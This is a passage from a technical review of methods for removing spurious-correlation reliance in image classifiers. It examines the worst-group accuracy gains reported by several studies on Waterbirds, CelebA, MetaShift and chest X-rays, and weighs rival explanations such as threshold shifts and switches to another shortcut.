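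Gandelsman and colleagues did not include a tuned threshold among the baselines. CLIP's threshold depends on the wording of the two class descriptions, so there is no reason to expect it to suit Waterbirds. Removing heads could also move the threshold, because each removed head's output is replaced with its average. If that average favours one description more than the head's usual output on these photographs does, the replacement shifts every score in the same direction. Removing either random heads or the location heads might raise WGA in this way.

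### Editing one weight until the worst group changes

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, correct a trained network by changing one last-layer weight. They copy the network and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise the spurious attribute. From the copy's activations and gradients, they identify the connection that matters most for the attribute, and then change the corresponding weight *w_j* in the original network:

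$$w_j^{\text{new}}=(1-\kappa)\,w_j-\kappa\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2-w_j^2+1}{w_j}$$

Here *w* is the list of weights for one class and *κ* is the strength of the edit, from 0 to 1. The feature's weight, initially *w_j*, reaches zero at *κ* = *w_j*²/(‖*w*‖² + 1). A stronger edit reverses its sign, which can make the network use the feature in the opposite direction. For example, if *w_j* is 0.5 and ‖*w*‖² is 1, the weight is zero at *κ* = 0.125 and −3.5 at *κ* = 1.

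The edit raised WGA from 75.3 to 93.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.8 to 84.9% on CelebA and from 62.1 to 78.3% on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs. The baselines did not include a tuned threshold. This omission matters most on CelebA, where Seo and Han reached 82.8% by changing only the threshold of an ERM network. Tuned thresholds in earlier studies reached only 77 to 82% on Waterbirds, so a threshold effect is less likely to explain the whole gain there.

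Hakemi and colleagues increase the strength until average accuracy drops too much or a different group becomes the worst. This rule requires knowing each group's accuracy, and therefore having group labels for some data, but their comparison lists the method as needing no group labels for training or validation.

On MetaShift, dogs were the worst group at first. Weak edits raised accuracy on both animals, which a threshold change could not do. Stronger edits made cats the worst group, and still stronger ones ruined the classifier. All the test animals appear with shelves, so the two groups are the two classes. The edit strength at which cats become the worst group may therefore reflect the balance between the classes more than reliance on the background.

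Worst-group accuracy can hide such a switch because it does not show which group is worst. Suppose a correction changes the toy classifier with *m* = 2, *r* = 0.5 and *b* = −1 in one of three ways. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Classifier | *r* | *b* | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | −1 | 93.3 | 69.1 | 99.98 | 99.4 | 69.1 |
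| Reliance removed | 0 | −1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 84.1 |
| Threshold moved too far | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.9 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Reliance reversed, offset halved | −0.5 | −0.5 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 84.1 |

All three changes raise WGA by 15 points, but only one removes the reliance. The worst group becomes the other bias-conflicting group when the threshold moves too far, and a bias-aligned group when the reliance reverses. A reader could distinguish these cases from the four group accuracies, but not from WGA alone.

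The worst group also changed in Delzer and Bender's results. On asymmetric Squares, last-layer retraining with SpRAy labels raised WGA from 12.0% to 45.2%, but a majority group replaced the minority group as the worst, so tracking only the minority group would have overstated the gain.

### Perfect correlation in the training data

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested sensitivity penalties on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird, so the training images alone were not enough to determine whether the label referred to the bird or the background. To supply the missing information, they used pairs of images showing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds to find the background direction, without telling the network which birds were waterbirds.

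Ordinary training of DINOv2, a pretrained network, gave a WGA of 51.6%. Penalties at the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three seeds. Each of the 256 birds in the test set appeared on both backgrounds, so the groups within a class contained the same birds and the earlier bound on flips applies exactly. Swapping the background can therefore change at most 4.6% of answers at a WGA of 97.7% and at most 14% at a WGA of 93%.

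Fel and colleagues separately measured how well the background could be detected from the features. With some penalties, the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly. With the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, detection fell to near chance, even for a newly fitted nonlinear detector.

When the penalised direction stayed fixed during training, the network could encode the background along a different one, so Fel and colleagues recalculated the direction at regular intervals. In one experiment, recalculating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. On frozen features, using the difference of means as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% when using the weights of a classifier trained to detect the background.

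They also tried the method on chest X-rays in which a drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung. WGA was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with group-balanced training. With directions from features that a language model had labeled spurious, some penalties matched or exceeded the balanced result. But the test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changed a group's accuracy by 4 points. Even the 23-point gap between ordinary and balanced training is smaller than the 27 points needed to distinguish single runs in an unpaired comparison.

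### Rival explanations that the designs excluded

In the table, "excluded" means that an explanation cannot account for most of the reported rise in WGA, and "open" means that it might.

| Study | Threshold | Class balance | Noise | Another shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delzer and Bender | Open | Excluded except on Follicles | Open for most rankings | Open |
| Marks and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Open |
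| Gandelsman and colleagues | Open | Excluded | Excluded for ViT-L | Open |
| Hakemi and colleagues | Open, mainly on CelebA | Open on CelebA | Excluded on Waterbirds and CelebA | Open |
| Fel and colleagues, Waterbirds | Open | Excluded | Excluded | Open |
| Fel and colleagues, X-rays | Open | Excluded | Open | Open |

Class balance cannot explain the results for CLIP, because Gandelsman and colleagues did not train it on Waterbirds. Nor can it explain the results for Fel and colleagues' penalties, because the ordinary networks learned from the same training labels. On Waterbirds, a tuned threshold might have raised the ordinary network's score and so reduced the measured gain, but it would not affect the bound on how often the corrected network's answers flip.

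None of the studies ruled out the possibility that the model had switched to another shortcut. Marks and colleagues came closest, because their reviewers looked for any feature irrelevant to profession and did not need to know in advance that gender was the problem. But they defined their test groups only by profession and gender, so all three of their scores could still have improved if the classifier had started to use another property that distinguished the professors from the nurses in both the training and test biographies.
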